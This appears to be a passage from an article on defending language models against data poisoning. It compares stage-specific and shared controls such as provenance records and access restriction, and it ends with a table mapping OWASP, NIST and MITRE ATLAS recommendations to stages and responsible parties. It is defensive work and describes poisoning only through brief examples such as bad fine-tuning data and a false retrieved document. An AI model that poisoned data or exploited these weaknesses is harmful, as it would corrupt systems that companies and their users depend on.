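| The company's document collection | Restrict, record and screen uploads | Delete the documents and their vectors |

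The best argument for controls that name a stage is that a company can check its own fine-tuning and embedding data but can only ask its supplier about the base model's. A single instruction to "verify data legitimacy" makes all three sound equally achievable. A list that separated the stages could include advice to focus on the data the company controls and to contain the model it can't inspect. It could also cover repair, which OWASP's lists mostly omit in favor of prevention.

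The controls an organisation can apply depend on who holds the data as well as on the stage. The original developer can filter its own pretraining corpus. A customer that pays another firm to fine-tune a model may have no access to the training examples. If a cloud provider manages a document collection, the customer may be unable to inspect the stored vectors. An instruction such as "screen fine-tuning data" would therefore need to specify which organisation should do it.

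### The case for controls that cover every stage

Provenance and access control are the controls most likely to work the same way at every stage. A provenance record shows where any item came from, when it arrived and who has changed it. Access control limits who can change it next. If both work, a company can stop many attackers before it has to recognise the poison.

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* argues that security teams' "real leverage is the write-access path". The guide covers pretraining corpora, fine-tuning and preference data, retrieval indexes and the material that agents read through their tools. Finding out who can write to a folder is usually easier than proving that every document in it is true. OWASP's AI Exchange takes a similar approach during development, treating the engineering environment and the supply chain as possible targets for attackers.

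Shared controls also avoid repetition. Separate OWASP entries for pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval poisoning would all recommend provenance records and source checks. A company that handled every stage would read the same advice three times, and OWASP would have to keep the copies consistent.

Access control is limited at pretraining, however, because a developer can restrict who alters its stored corpus but not who publishes pages on the web. The developer can collect only from sites it trusts, but this doesn't restrict who can write to those sites. A company that downloads the finished model cannot control access even to the stored corpus.

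Provenance records are useful at every stage, but the details they need differ. For a web page, the developer might record the address, date and hash. For a fine-tuning example, useful details include who wrote the answer and who approved it. For a retrieved document, the company needs to know who uploaded it and which answers have used it. These records identify where content came from but don't establish that it is accurate, so the contractor's refund page can be false even if its provenance record is complete and names him.

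A complete record is still useful after someone discovers the poison. If one contractor supplied bad fine-tuning examples, the company can use the record to find everything else that contractor wrote and every model trained on it. How much this helps depends on how quickly the company can act. It can remove a document at once, but replacing a base model may mean waiting for another organisation to train one.

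There is little evidence on how to divide a security budget between the stages. Vectra AI found no figure for how often data poisoning occurs in any analyst or survey source it checked. A company therefore can't use incident rates to decide whether to protect its fine-tuning data or its document collection first. It can instead compare who has access to each, what the poisoned system could do, and how long a repair would take.

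The table below is one workable list, which keeps the shared controls and adds the stage and responsible organisation to each. "Any training" covers pretraining and fine-tuning, including the training of an embedding model. The stage and organisation are interpretations of the recommendations unless the framework names them.

| Control | Stage | Who can apply it | Framework that recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
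| Record the source and history of data | Any training | Whoever collects or supplies the data | OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS |
| Compare downloaded pages with published hashes | Mainly pretraining | The dataset publisher and the model developer together | NIST |
| Filter or sanitise training data | Any training; hardest for pretraining | Whoever trains the model | OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS |
| Restrict access to stored training data | Any training | Whoever stores the data | NIST and MITRE ATLAS |
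| Keep datasets under version control | Any training | Whoever maintains the dataset | OWASP 2025 |
| Monitor training loss | Any training; most useful for small datasets | Whoever runs the training | OWASP |
| Check a model file's checksum | After training, before use | The buyer, if the developer publishes the checksum | MITRE ATLAS |
| Test the finished model and run red-team exercises | After any training | The developer, or a customer with enough access to query the model | OWASP and MITRE ATLAS |
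| Partition the vector database by permission | Retrieval | Whoever runs the database | OWASP LLM08:2025 |
| Check documents before indexing them | Retrieval | Whoever maintains the collection | OWASP LLM08:2025 |
| Check retrieved documents before the model reads them | Retrieval | Whoever runs the application | MITRE ATLAS |
| Keep unalterable logs of retrieval | Retrieval | Whoever runs the application or database | OWASP LLM08:2025 |
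| Limit the damage a deceived model can do | Every stage | Whoever designs or runs the application | NIST, and OWASP 2026 according to Mend.io |
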